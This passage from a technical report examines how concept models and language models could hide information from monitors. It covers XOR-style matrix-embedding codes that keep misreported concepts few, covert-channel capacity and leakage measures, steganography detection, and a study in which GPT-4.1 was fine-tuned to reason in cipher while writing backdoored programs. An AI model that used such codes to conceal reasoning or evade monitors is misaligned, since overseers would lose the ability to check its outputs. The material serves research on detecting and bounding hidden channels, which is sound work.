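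A small example shows how the receiver can decode a message without knowing the cover. Three concepts are numbered in binary, with hooked beak as 01, black wings as 10 and long tail as 11. The receiver combines the numbers of all the concepts reported as present, digit by digit with XOR, to get a two-bit message. If a bird has a hooked beak and black wings but a short tail, the true values give 01 XOR 10 = 11, so the encoder can send 11 without misreporting any concept. It can send each of the other three messages by misreporting one concept.

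| Message | Hooked beak | Black wings | Long tail | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Hooked beak |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Black wings |
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Long tail |

This method works for any bird, because misreporting a concept changes the result by exactly that concept's number. With four-digit numbers, it uses 15 concepts to send four bits and misreports at most one concept. Two such groups send eight bits, enough to identify the species, with at most two wrong values among the 112 concepts.

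*Approaching Maximum Embedding Efficiency on Small Covers Using Staircase-Generator Codes* (2015) calls this family of techniques matrix embedding. It improves on the crudest method, which writes the message straight into eight concept values and ignores what those concepts are supposed to describe, so that each value is right by chance half the time. *Steganographic Codes* gives the same figure for messages written into the lowest bit of each pixel in an image, which sends two bits for each change. The table shows how much sending eight bits per photograph distorts the concept values if all messages are equally likely.

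| Method | Wrong values per photograph | Average error rate over 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writing into eight concepts | 4.0 | 3.6% |
| Two groups of 15 concepts | 1.9 | 1.7% |
| Limit for very long lists | 0.96 | 0.9% |

Two groups of 15 concepts could therefore carry the species with an error rate about half the 3.4% of the independent and sequential bird models. Direct writing would need an error rate only slightly above 3.4%. A monitor who checked each concept separately would easily notice direct writing, because eight concepts would be wrong half the time. With the grouped code, each of the 30 concepts would be wrong in only about one photograph in 16.

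A bird model that has to send the species within one photograph cannot reach the limit in the last row, because random linear codes approach it only as the cover grows, and 112 values is a short cover. A linear head can read a message that was written directly, but it cannot compute the XOR needed to decode a grouped code. Ordinary training is also unlikely to find a grouped code, because changing a single value changes the message completely, which leaves gradient descent few gradual improvements to follow. A strategic model with a more flexible head could, in principle, choose such a code deliberately.

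### How much added noise reduces the limit

A designer can try to drown out hidden information by adding random noise to the concept values before the head receives them. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, quote Shannon's formula for a continuous signal with normally distributed noise, C = W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per unit of time. Here W is the signal's bandwidth, P its average power and N the power of the noise. Such a signal amounts to 2W separate numbers per unit of time, so the capacity for a single number is

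½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits.

In a concept model, P is the average squared size of the hidden variation and N is the variance of the noise. If N is ten times P, each value can carry only about 0.069 bits, but 112 values together can carry 7.7 bits, just enough to identify the species. Noise this strong would also blur the legitimate concept values. If the hidden variation were typically about 0.1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly a third of the difference between 0 for a straight beak and 1 for a hooked one.

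The result assumes a limit on P. If the encoder can make its concept values less accurate, it can increase the hidden variation and partly overcome the noise. The receiver may not need to know the legitimate values to recover the hidden information. *The Duality Between Information Embedding and Source Coding With Side Information* (Barron, Chen and Wornell, 2003) shows that for normally distributed signals and noise, the capacity is the same whether or not the receiver knows the original signal.

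With hard concepts and added noise, a receiver without access to the true concepts can recover less hidden information than one with access. Suppose true values behave like fair coins, the encoder may get 5% of them wrong, and the designer then flips another 5% at random. Without the random flips, the limit for 112 concepts is 32 bits. With them, it falls to about 19 bits for a receiver with access to the true concepts and, by Wang and Moulin's formula, to about 12 bits for one without. An ordinary head doesn't have the true concepts, so the 12-bit limit applies, which is still enough to identify the species. The flips also nearly double the number of wrong concept values that the head and the monitor must handle.

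Moskowitz and Kang found the same trade-off in a database whose copies all had to approve each update. A program with secret information could send a 1 to a lower-level user by voting against an update, or try to send a 0 by voting for it, but a vote against the update by any other user would turn the 0 into a 1. With 13 other users who each vote against an update 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits per attempt. These votes also delay legitimate updates. If all 15 participants vote this way and no one is leaking anything, an update needs almost five attempts on average to pass.

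### Why capacity alone misleads

Moskowitz and Kang also describe a channel that has zero capacity but delivers short messages without error. It sends the first bit in one tick of the clock and takes twice as long for each bit after that. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick. Capacity is defined by the long-run rate, which is zero here because the average approaches zero as n grows. Yet the first four bits take only 15 ticks. In another of their examples, a channel sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, but 100 bits might be all an attacker needs.

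Moskowitz and Kang propose supplementing capacity with a small message criterion, which defines how much leakage a system may allow in terms of the message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and the fidelity with which it arrives. Leaking a ten-bit secret may be harmless if it takes a week, but not if it takes a second. The criterion can also be stricter for more sensitive information. Moskowitz and Kang do not give standard values for length, time or fidelity, so a designer still has to decide what would be harmful in each case.

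For a concept model, the message may be only as long as the decision, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer. The time available to send it depends on who receives it. A head that treats each photograph separately has to get the whole message from one set of concept values, but someone who collects the values from many photographs can combine small leaks over a much longer time.

An encoder with a low average error rate can still hide a large message in one photograph. Suppose the average error rate is 0.1%, which limits the extra information to 1.3 bits per photograph on average. This rate allows about 11 wrong values in every 100 photographs. The encoder could report every concept correctly in 99 of them and put all 11 mistakes in the hundredth. There are about 2⁴⁹ ways to choose which 11 of the 112 values are wrong, so a receiver who knew the true concepts could get about 49 bits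 from that photograph. For any single input, the only bound that always holds for hard concepts is k bits, one for each concept.

Capacity can also understate how many values an encoder must change to send a short message. By the formula, 112 concepts could carry one bit per photograph with only one wrong value in about every 12 photographs, but this would require coding over many photographs at once. To send one bit reliably within a single photograph, with 0 and 1 equally likely, an encoder has to change at least one value in half the photographs, which is about six times as many wrong values.

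Moskowitz later took the argument further with LiWu Chang and Richard Newman in the workshop paper "Capacity is the Wrong Paradigm". According to Serban and Hosmer (2002), in *Review of New Security Paradigms 2002 Workshop Papers*, the paper accepts capacity as the prevailing way to assess covert channels but argues that it is wrong for steganography. It proposes a measure called capability, which combines how much a hidden channel can carry with how easily others can detect it and how well the message survives interference. In a concept model, interference could include rounding, added noise or a person's corrections. A code in the exact value of a soft concept may carry many bits but disappear when the value is rounded, while a code in the mistakes of hard concepts carries less but survives rounding.

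Millen's measure of bits per trial also has to be combined with the number of trials. If Y looks at the machine very often, X may rarely have time to issue a command between outputs, so most trials carry little information. If Y looks rarely, each trial may carry more, but there are few trials. Likewise, a figure in bits per photograph has to be combined with the number of photographs the model processes.

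### Old limits on bits per second

In its 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense classed a covert channel as "high" if it could carry more than 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system could hardly count as secure if it leaked information as fast as a terminal displayed it. The department was more tolerant of channels below one bit per second, since removing them could be expensive and slow the system down for legitimate users.

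Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that these figures were only guidelines, and that officials kept expanding and revising them. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) also makes recommendations that are not in the original criteria. Engineers often called the rates "bandwidths". Moskowitz and Kang criticize this usage because bandwidth is only one of the quantities that determine the capacity of a continuous channel.

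By 1999, Millen considered the threshold of 100 bits per second outdated. It was based on teletype terminals, which had largely gone out of use, and nearly unavoidable channels in computer hardware could carry thousands of bits per second. But even the lower threshold of one bit per second could allow too much leakage. Millen points out that the most valuable information on a computer may be a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes at that rate.

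## What a leak is worth to its receiver

The harm a leaked bit does depends on what its receiver can do with it. One bit of a 512-bit key is almost useless by itself, but one bit can reveal whether a patient's cancer has spread. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures a leak by how much an observation helps someone guess a secret or make a decision that depends on it. In a concept model, the secret can be any fact about the input that the concept names do not describe, and the observation is the set of concept values.

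### Two programs with similar leaks

Much of the early work in this field measured leaks by mutual information. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, uses two short programs to show how badly this can mislead. Both receive a secret number, and all values of it are equally likely. If the secret has 64 bits, the programs work as follows:

- The first outputs the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1.
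- The second always outputs the last nine bits of the secret.

The first program's output has an entropy of about 8.17 bits. The rare outputs that reveal the secret contribute 64/8 = 8 bits, and the common output contributes the other 0.17. Because the secret determines the output, this entropy is also the mutual information between the two. By this measure, the second program leaks slightly more, at 9 bits.

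Yet the first program's output reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while the second's always leaves 55 bits unknown, so a guess has a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of being right. Mutual information doesn't reflect this difference because it is an average. After the first program runs, the remaining uncertainty is either zero or nearly 64 bits, which averages to about 56. An encoder that revealed everything about one photograph in eight and nothing extra about the rest could look equally harmless by this measure.

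### Vulnerability and min-capacity

Smith's alternative starts from the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Let π(x) be the probability of secret x, and p(y|x) the probability that the system outputs y when the secret is x. The prior vulnerability is the chance of a correct guess before seeing the output, and the posterior vulnerability is the average chance afterwards:

V(π) = maxₓ π(x),

V(π,C) = Σ_y maxₓ π(x) p(y|x).

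C is the table of probabilities p(y|x). Min-entropy leakage is log₂ of V(π,C)/V(π), the factor by which seeing the output raises the probability of a correct guess. It is about 61 bits for Smith's first program and 9 for the second, which reverses the earlier ranking.

Suppose a small concept layer has two hard concepts, "hooked beak" and "black wings", and four new species, E to H, all have both features. An accurate encoder would output 11 for every photograph, so any information the outputs give about the species comes from the encoder's mistakes. The table gives the probability of each pair of values for each species.

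| Species | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| H | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Column maximum | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the species are equally likely, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. A receiver who sees the pattern should guess E for 11, F for 10, G for 01 and H for 00. These guesses are right (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 50% of the time. Seeing the pattern doubles the chance of a correct guess, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, while the mutual information is only 0.53 bits.

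The leakage depends on how common each species is. If half the photographs show E, a quarter F, and an eighth each G and H, the chance of a correct guess rises only from 50% to 65%, a leakage of 0.38 bits. Min-capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors. Min-capacity equals the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima, which here is log₂ 2 = 1 bit (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014, *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*). The posterior vulnerability cannot exceed the largest prior probability times that sum, and it reaches this limit when all secrets are equally likely.

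The channel matrix for a layer of k hard concepts has 2ᵏ columns, and no entry is greater than 1, so the layer's min-capacity is at most k bits. This bound holds for every encoder and matches the limit from counting patterns. Min-capacity is never lower than Shannon capacity, and the two are equal when the encoder is deterministic.

The error-rate bound on extra information does not apply to min-capacity, because an encoder can concentrate its mistakes on a few inputs. If some input always produces a pattern, that pattern's column maximum is 1, however rare the pattern is. Min-capacity is therefore a conservative measure for a strategic sender, but a poor guide to what an ordinary encoder leaks.

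### Receivers with other goals

Smith adds a program that always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret. Its receiver has a one-in-eight chance of guessing the secret correctly, almost exactly the same as with the program that reveals everything one time in eight. Which program is worse depends on the receiver's situation. A receiver allowed eight guesses can always find the secret with the new program. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the earlier program may be worse, because its receiver can tell when the whole secret has been revealed and guess only then.

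Gain functions let an analyst describe such differences. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced them. A gain function g(w,x) gives the value to the receiver of choosing w when the secret is x. Here w can be a guess at the secret, a guess at part of it, a short list of candidates, or a decision such as whether to treat a patient. The receiver picks the choice with the highest expected gain, before and after seeing the output:

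V_g(π) = max_w Σₓ π(x) g(w,x),

V_g(π,C) = Σ_y max_w Σₓ π(x) p(y|x) g(w,x).

The g-leakage is log₂ of the receiver's best expected gain after seeing the leak divided by its best expected gain before. If the gain is 1 for guessing the exact secret and 0 for any other guess, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

Suppose a receiver of the two-concept layer may name two species and gains 1 if either is right. The species are equally likely, so the expected gain before seeing the pattern is 0.5. After seeing it, the receiver names the two most likely species and gains (1.7 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.725 on average. Seeing the pattern therefore multiplies the expected gain by 1.45, compared with 2 when the receiver has a single guess.

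The two-guess receiver illustrates a general theorem that Alvim and colleagues call the Miracle Theorem. For every prior and every gain function without negative values, g-leakage is at most min-capacity. The proof replaces each probability in a column by that column's maximum. Since no gain is negative, the replacement can only raise the receiver's expected gain. All secrets now have the same chance of producing the output, so seeing it gives the receiver no reason to change the original choice. The column therefore contributes at most its maximum times V_g(π), and adding up the columns gives

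V_g(π,C) ≤ V_g(π) × Σ_y maxₓ p(y|x).

A layer of k hard concepts therefore multiplies any receiver's expected gain by at most 2ᵏ. A designer can apply this bound without knowing what the receiver wants or already believes. The bound also covers secrets outside the input. If a patient's biopsy image is correlated with a disease that nobody has yet linked to it, concept values computed from the image may help a receiver guess that disease, but the improvement is still at most a factor of 2ᵏ.

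### What one bit can do

The factor is often too large to be useful. For 112 hard concepts it is 2¹¹², but the chance of naming one of 200 equally likely species can rise by a factor of at most 200. Even eight concepts give a factor of 256, which exceeds that maximum. The bound is useful only for very short layers. For example, a single hard concept can raise the chance of naming the species from 0.5% to at most 1%.

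But a single bit can also trigger different behavior in a head. Suppose a small mark appears in one photograph in a thousand, and the encoder encodes its presence exactly in one hard value. The mutual information between the mark and the value is about 0.011 bits. The min-entropy leakage is only 0.0014 bits, because someone who always guesses "no mark" is already right 99.9% of the time. Despite these small figures, the head can now give a different answer to the marked photograph and normal answers to the other 999.

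We can express this as a gain function in which deviating from normal behavior is worth 1 when the mark is present and −1 when it is absent, perhaps because someone would notice. Normal behavior is worth 0. Without the signal, the best choice is never to deviate, which gives an expected gain of 0. With the signal, the expected gain is 0.001 per photograph, or a thousand successful deviations in a million photographs. Multiplying 0 by a finite factor cannot give 0.001. The theorem does not apply here because some gains are negative.

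Adding 1 to every gain makes the theorem apply without changing any of the head's choices. The expected gain then rises from 1 to 1.001, far below the doubling that the theorem permits. The guarantee therefore does not rule out the behavior that would worry someone monitoring the head.

The difference between the gains is 0.001 in both versions, because adding a constant does not affect it. Alvim and colleagues call this difference additive leakage and give the example of a system that stores 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of them at random. For someone who wants the whole list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For someone who wants any one user's password, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances increase by a factor of 2¹⁰, but only the second increase does any harm. The difference can mislead too. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is more significant than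 one from 0.4 to 0.7, although the difference is 0.3 in both cases. As a rough rule, they suggest treating a leak as significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

By that rule, the signal about the mark would count as minor because its additive leakage is tiny. But its importance depends on what one deviation can do, which the gain function has to reflect. For a known prior, Alvim and colleagues show how to find the largest additive leakage over all gain functions in which the gain from any one choice varies by at most 1. For a perfect signal about the mark, this maximum is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002 per photograph. If a wrong decision could cost a million dollars, the limit would be about $2,000 per photograph, which is not negligible.

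### Later stages and repeated use

Alvim and colleagues state a counterpart of the data-processing inequality for these measures that holds for every prior and gain function. Without a bypass, therefore, no receiver can gain more from the model's decision than from its concept values. The min-capacity of two stages in a row is also at most the smaller of their separate min-capacities, so a rounding step limits how much can leak to any later stage, whatever the encoder does.

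One system leaks no more than another to every possible receiver exactly when its output could be produced by processing the other's. Rounding an encoder's values is a form of processing, so it never helps any receiver. Two separately trained encoders are rarely related in this way, and when neither's output can be produced from the other's, each leaks more than the other to some receiver. The same is true of Smith's two programs, one of which always withholds three bits while the other reveals everything one time in eight.

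Leaks also accumulate over repeated use. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) distinguishes uses that each have their own secret from uses that all share one. With separate secrets and independent errors, each column maximum of the combined table is the product of the individual maxima, so min-capacities add. Ten photographs sent through the two-concept layer can leak up to 10 bits. If the ten species are independent and equally likely, the chance of naming them all correctly rises from 4⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰.

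When all the photographs show the same species, each new one improves the same guess. If the errors are independent, the chance of naming the species in the example is 50% after one photograph, 64% after two and 94% after ten. The sum of the min-capacities is still an upper limit, but it stops being informative once it reaches 2 bits, which is enough to identify one of four equally likely species. Showing a deterministic encoder the same photograph again adds nothing, because the encoder outputs the same values.

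Adding up leaks can greatly overstate the total when the observations overlap. Smith compares two ways of finding a secret number by asking yes-or-no questions. Asking "is it this number?" has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit, and so does asking "is it larger than this number?". Yet 20 questions of the first kind let a receiver distinguish at most 21 cases, while 20 well-chosen questions of the second kind let it distinguish more than a million. A designer who knows only that each answer leaks 1 bit has to assume that the receiver can distinguish the larger number of cases.

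### Estimating the leak of a trained encoder

Exact leakage figures require the probabilities p(y|x), which an analyst cannot read off a neural encoder's weights. The analyst has to run the encoder on many inputs with known secrets and estimate the leakage from the outputs. Counting how often each output occurs with each secret works poorly for 112 hard concepts, because they have 2¹¹² possible patterns. The analyst will not have seen most of the patterns in a new set of photographs, so the counts give no basis for guessing their secrets.

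Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, proposed using machine learning instead of counting. With certain learning methods, the error rate of a classifier that predicts the secret from the output approaches the lowest possible rate as the number of examples grows. The posterior vulnerability is 1 minus that lowest rate. One such method, nearest-neighbor classification, predicts the secret based on the most similar outputs in the training data. On one artificial system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, it needed 333 examples to get close to the true value, while counting needed 35,016.

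The nearest-neighbor classifier's advantage over counting depends on similar outputs coming from the same secret. With another setting of the same system, both methods needed about 153,000 examples. On a system built to mislead the nearest-neighbor classifier, the classifier needed about 30,000 examples and counting needed about 23,000. A grouped code, such as the one that numbers the concepts in binary, would cause a similar problem. Cherubin and colleagues stress that no estimator can guarantee accuracy on every system from a finite number of examples, so they recommend trying several.

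Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to other gain functions in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*. They alter the training data to reflect the gains, so that an ordinary classifier learns the most valuable choice instead of the most likely secret. Their analysis separates the error from measuring the classifier on a limited test set from the gap between that classifier and the best possible one. If gains lie between 0 and 1, their bound implies that 10,000 test examples give a classifier's average gain to within 0.02 with more than 99.9% confidence. A larger test set does not reduce the gap to the best classifier. Apart from test-set error, the method therefore gives only a lower bound on the best possible average gain, just as the probes for mutual information give only a lower bound.

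As a rough example, the joint model of Koh and colleagues names the bird species correctly 80.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a blind guess. The model's head, which is the receiver here, is therefore right about 160 times as often as a blind guess, so the concept values leak at least 7.3 bits about the species by the min-entropy measure. Most of this may be information that the concepts are meant to carry. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues report for the per-image attributes was right 37.5% of the time. The model's concept values a little more than double that rate, which is a gain of about 1.1 bits. The hidden part could be smaller than this, because a better classifier might get more out of the attributes.

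Random samples are also likely to miss a signal that the encoder rarely sends. A designer can avoid estimating the encoder's probabilities by adding a stage whose probabilities are known, such as one that flips each hard value at random with probability p before the head receives it. This stage has two columns for each concept, both with a maximum of 1 − p, so its min-capacity is log₂(2(1 − p)) bits per concept. The encoder cannot send more than this through the stage, but the limit falls slowly as p rises. With 5% of values flipped, it is still 0.93 bits per concept, or about 104 bits for 112 concepts. To reduce the total to the 7.64 bits needed to name a species, the stage would have to flip about 48% of the values, and flipping 50% would destroy all information. Shannon capacity falls to the same total when about 35% of the values are flipped.

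For soft values, the sum over columns becomes an area under a curve. If a value lies between 0 and 1 and the designer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the min-capacity is log₂(1 + 1/(σ√(2π))) bits. With σ = 0.32, as in the earlier example, this is about 1.17 bits, more than the 1 bit that remains after simple rounding. If the values are unbounded logits, the min-capacity is infinite, and a finite guarantee has to leave out some unlikely outcomes. *On the Information Leakage Envelope of the Gaussian Mechanism* (2026) studies such guarantees, which may fail with a small probability δ. For a normally distributed secret and a sufficiently small δ, it gives an exact formula for the worst leakage that any deterministic processing of the noisy value can cause.

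## Detecting hidden information

The bounds so far limit what an encoder could hide, but a monitor also needs to find out whether a particular encoder is hiding anything. The monitor can examine the signal itself or watch what the receiver does with it.

### Comparing the signal with innocent ones

Steganography means hiding a message in a signal so that an observer does not notice that there is one. The classical way to detect it is to compare suspect signals with the cover distribution, which is the distribution of signals that carry no hidden message. Let P_C(z) be the probability of signal z when there is no message, and P_S(z) its probability when there is one. The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the difference between the two distributions by relative entropy. In the notation of *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, this is

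D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ_z P_C(z) log₂(P_C(z)/P_S(z)).

Relative entropy is the average evidence, in bits, that a signal with no hidden message provides that it has none. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if this relative entropy is at most ε.

A small ε limits every possible test. A test turns the signal into a verdict, "message" or "no message", and processing cannot increase relative entropy. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, uses this fact to bound a test's errors. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of missed messages, then

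α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ D(P_C‖P_S).

Suppose an honest encoder reports a hooked beak in 50% of photographs, and an encoder that hides a message does so in 60%. The relative entropy is about 0.029 bits per photograph, or 2.9 bits for 100 independent photographs. By the formula, a test on those 100 photographs with a 5% false alarm rate must miss at least 9% of hidden messages. The best actual test raises the alarm when the encoder reports 59 or more hooked beaks. It gives a false alarm about 4% of the time and misses about 38% of messages. With 1,000 photographs and a cutoff of 550, both error rates fall below 0.1%.

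Cachin's definition covers every test, including tests that no computer could finish. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, require only that no efficient test works. In their definition, a warden sends requests to a black box. The box either hides messages of the warden's choosing in its replies or sends innocent signals of the same length. The warden knows the hiding method and the cover distribution, but not the secret key, and has to decide which kind of box it is. The warden's advantage is

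|Pr("message" | message) − Pr("message" | no message)|,

and the system is secure if no warden with limited time and a limited number of requests has more than a tiny advantage. A system can meet this definition even though the two distributions differ, as long as finding the difference would take too much computation.

### Signals that pass every test

If the two distributions match exactly, the relative entropy is zero and the system is perfectly secure. The formula then gives α = 1 − β, so a test that detects 30% of hidden messages also flags 30% of innocent signals. More signals or more computing power do not improve detection. Such hiding is possible because innocent signals often contain random choices, and an encrypted message looks just as random to anyone without the key. The sender can use the encrypted message to make those choices without changing the signal's statistics.

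Ker describes two theoretical routes to perfect security. A sender can know the cover distribution exactly and match it, or draw innocent signals until one fits the message. Hopper and colleagues take the second route, which needs more draws as messages grow. They prove that a system that works with any source and makes at most t draws per block of signals can hide only about log₂ t bits in each block. Naming one of 200 species would therefore take about 200 draws. The security proof also assumes that the draws are independent and come from exactly the right distribution. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human source may not meet these conditions, and that a real warden would exploit the failure.

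Even in theory, perfect security is not always available at a useful rate. Ryabko and Ryabko (2009) report in *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography* that perfectly secure systems exist for a wide class of sources and hide information in proportion to the signal's length. But for some highly complex sources, any such system would have to be about as complex as the source.

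All of these methods work only if innocent signals vary. A deterministic encoder produces only one output for each photograph, so a monitor that has the photographs and a trusted copy of the clean encoder could detect any change by comparing outputs. It is hard, though, to get a copy that the monitor has reason to trust.

### The square-root law

A sender who does not know the cover distribution exactly will usually leave a small statistical trace. Ker states a theorem about how quickly such traces add up. The cover consists of n independent binary values, each of which is 1 with probability p. The sender uses about m of them, chosen at random, for the message, and these are 1 with a different probability q. As n grows, there are two outcomes:

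- If m grows faster than √n, some test becomes as accurate as the monitor likes.
- If m grows more slowly than √n, every test becomes little better than guessing.

The message shifts the expected number of 1s by m(q − p), while chance makes that number vary by about √(np(1 − p)). Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.6. In a cover of 10,000 values, a message that uses 1,000 of them shifts the count by 100, which is two standard deviations, the same separation as in the example with 100 photographs. In a cover of a million values, which is 100 times as large, the standard deviation is 500, so a message that is no easier to detect can use only 10,000 values, ten times as many as before.

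Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the theorem in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) to covers in which each value depends on the one before it. Both versions apply only if the hidden message changes the distribution of the signal. A secret key much shorter than the message makes the altered values easier to locate. In *The square root law of steganography* (2017), Ker distinguishes the theorem from the looser rule of thumb that safe capacity grows with the square root of the cover's size, and considers the rule a robust guide.

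The law limits the number of altered values more directly than the number of hidden bits. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that, without noise, about √n changes can carry a message on the order of √n log n bits. It also notes that a sender who can write the cover, instead of only modifying an existing one, can break the law and hide a number of bits proportional to n. Wang and Moulin likewise derive a constant rate for perfectly secure systems. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the conflicting results mainly to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.

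A designer cannot rely on the square-root law to limit a strategic encoder, because the encoder writes every concept value itself. The law is more useful against leakage from ordinary training, because that leakage was not shaped to match any cover distribution. If such a leak changes the statistics at a constant rate, a monitor with a clean reference can detect it by collecting more photographs.

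### Why models have no clean reference

An analyst who suspects that a photograph hides a message can compare it with innocent photographs taken with the same camera. A model's signals have no such independent source of innocent examples. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that the problem is circular for language models that write out their reasoning, because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which pieces of reasoning hide messages. Normal reasoning also differs between models and training methods, so examples from one model may be a poor reference for another.

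Unusual signals can be harmless too. Anwar and colleagues show a passage in which OpenAI's o3 model used strange words in its reasoning, and say it is unclear whether the words had a hidden meaning. In concept models, two bird encoders were usually easy for a classifier to tell apart even when they had the same training settings, so a statistical difference from a reference encoder does not show that an encoder is sending a message.

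The lack of a reference hinders the monitor more than the sender. Filler and colleagues doubted that anyone would build perfectly secure systems for complex media, because neither the sender nor the monitor knows the source exactly. But a program that controls a language model's sampling can calculate the probability of every possible next word, and Anwar and colleagues cite methods that hide a message while preserving those probabilities. The Alignment Project, an international research fund, wants researchers to work on bounding and preventing hidden information in model outputs.

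### Information that a reader can use

Anwar and colleagues propose detecting hidden information by its effects on the receiver. A sender usually hides a message so that someone can use it, and a receiver who knows the code should then do better with the signal than an equally capable reader who doesn't. Their measure builds on usable information, or V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020.

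Let V be the set of prediction methods available to a reader, X what the reader already knows, Z the signal and Y the answer. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any method in V achieves when predicting Y from X. The usable information in the signal is

I_V(Z→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z).

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary conditional mutual information. With a restricted V, it can be much smaller. In the XOR code, for example, a reader limited to linear classifiers can use none of the 1 bit that the two concept values carry about the label. Adding a third value that shows whether the first two differ lets the same reader use the full bit. Processing a signal can therefore increase its usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information.

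Log loss is awkward for comparing language models, so Anwar and colleagues replace it with any measure of success, such as accuracy. They define the information in a signal as how much the signal improves the reader's best achievable score. This is like additive leakage, except that the reader can use only the methods in V.

The comparison needs a trusted reader without the code, which the paper calls a sentinel. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

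Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

The gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's, I_rec − I_sen. Dividing it by I_rec gives the normalized gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, which is 0 if the receiver and the sentinel improve equally and 1 if only the receiver improves. If a signal raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points and the normalized gap is 0.75.

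The measure is related to the older theory. Suppose the task is to say whether a signal hides a message, both cases are equally likely, and the receiver always knows the answer. The normalized gap then equals 1 − TV, where TV is the largest difference, over all sets of signals, between a set's probability with a hidden message and its probability without one. Under perfect security, TV is 0 and the gap is 1. The method can therefore detect a message that no test of the signal can find, provided the monitor can observe a receiver who uses the message.

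### Experiments with known codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted themselves. One experiment used a puzzle in which a model tracks a coin through a series of flips. They trained three versions of a small language model. One reasoned in plain words, another used two code words for the sides of the coin, and the third used four, including those two. The prompts supplied the code words, so the experiment does not test whether models invent codes by themselves.

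| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | Plain words | 0.92 |
| Two code words | Plain words | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |

The gap was close to zero when the receiver and the sentinel were the same model. In both of the lower rows, the sentinel lacks two of the receiver's code words, yet the gaps differ greatly. Knowing part of a code apparently makes the rest easier to work out or less necessary. Anwar and colleagues conclude that monitors have to measure how well a sentinel reads, not just count the code words it lacks.

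A sentinel's success also depends on how long it can reason. The researchers told two sentinels to decode any code words in the reasoning they read, and made them continue until they had written a set amount of text. As that amount increased, the gap shrank, and the sentinels more often stated the meaning of the code words. A gap measured when a sentinel reasons briefly may therefore disappear when it reasons for longer.

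The gap can also guide training. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser, a model that rewrites another model's reasoning, to reduce the gap without making the receiver's answers worse. Without that condition, it could close the gap by destroying the information for both readers. For the version with four code words, the normalized gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06, while a paraphraser with no reward for closing the gap left it at 0.91. The sentinel's accuracy gain from the reasoning rose from 3.5 to 48 percentage points and the receiver's stayed at 51, so the trained paraphraser had in effect learned to translate the code.

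Other tests show that the result depends heavily on the choice of task. The researchers applied a simple cipher that scrambled words but left numbers intact. On school mathematics problems, the sentinel could still find the answer as well as the receiver, so the normalized gap was only about 0.01 even when the cipher covered every word. When the task was to detect remarks about being tested, which the researchers had inserted into some of the reasoning, the normalized gap for the same kind of text was close to 1.

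The choice of sentinel matters just as much. In a harder experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs containing a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a secret input triggers. The audit measured how often each reader could recover that input from the reasoning. As the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000, the normalized gap rose from 0.32 to 1.00 with GPT-5 as the sentinel, but only from −0.11 to 0.20 with an unmodified GPT-4.1.

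The normalized gap reached its maximum of 1.00 after 6,000 examples because GPT-5 recovered nothing. The receiver itself recovered the secret only 23.5% of the time, down from 87% after 5,000 examples. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer to the ciphered text, so much of its gap may reflect unwillingness to try.

### A code that anyone can read

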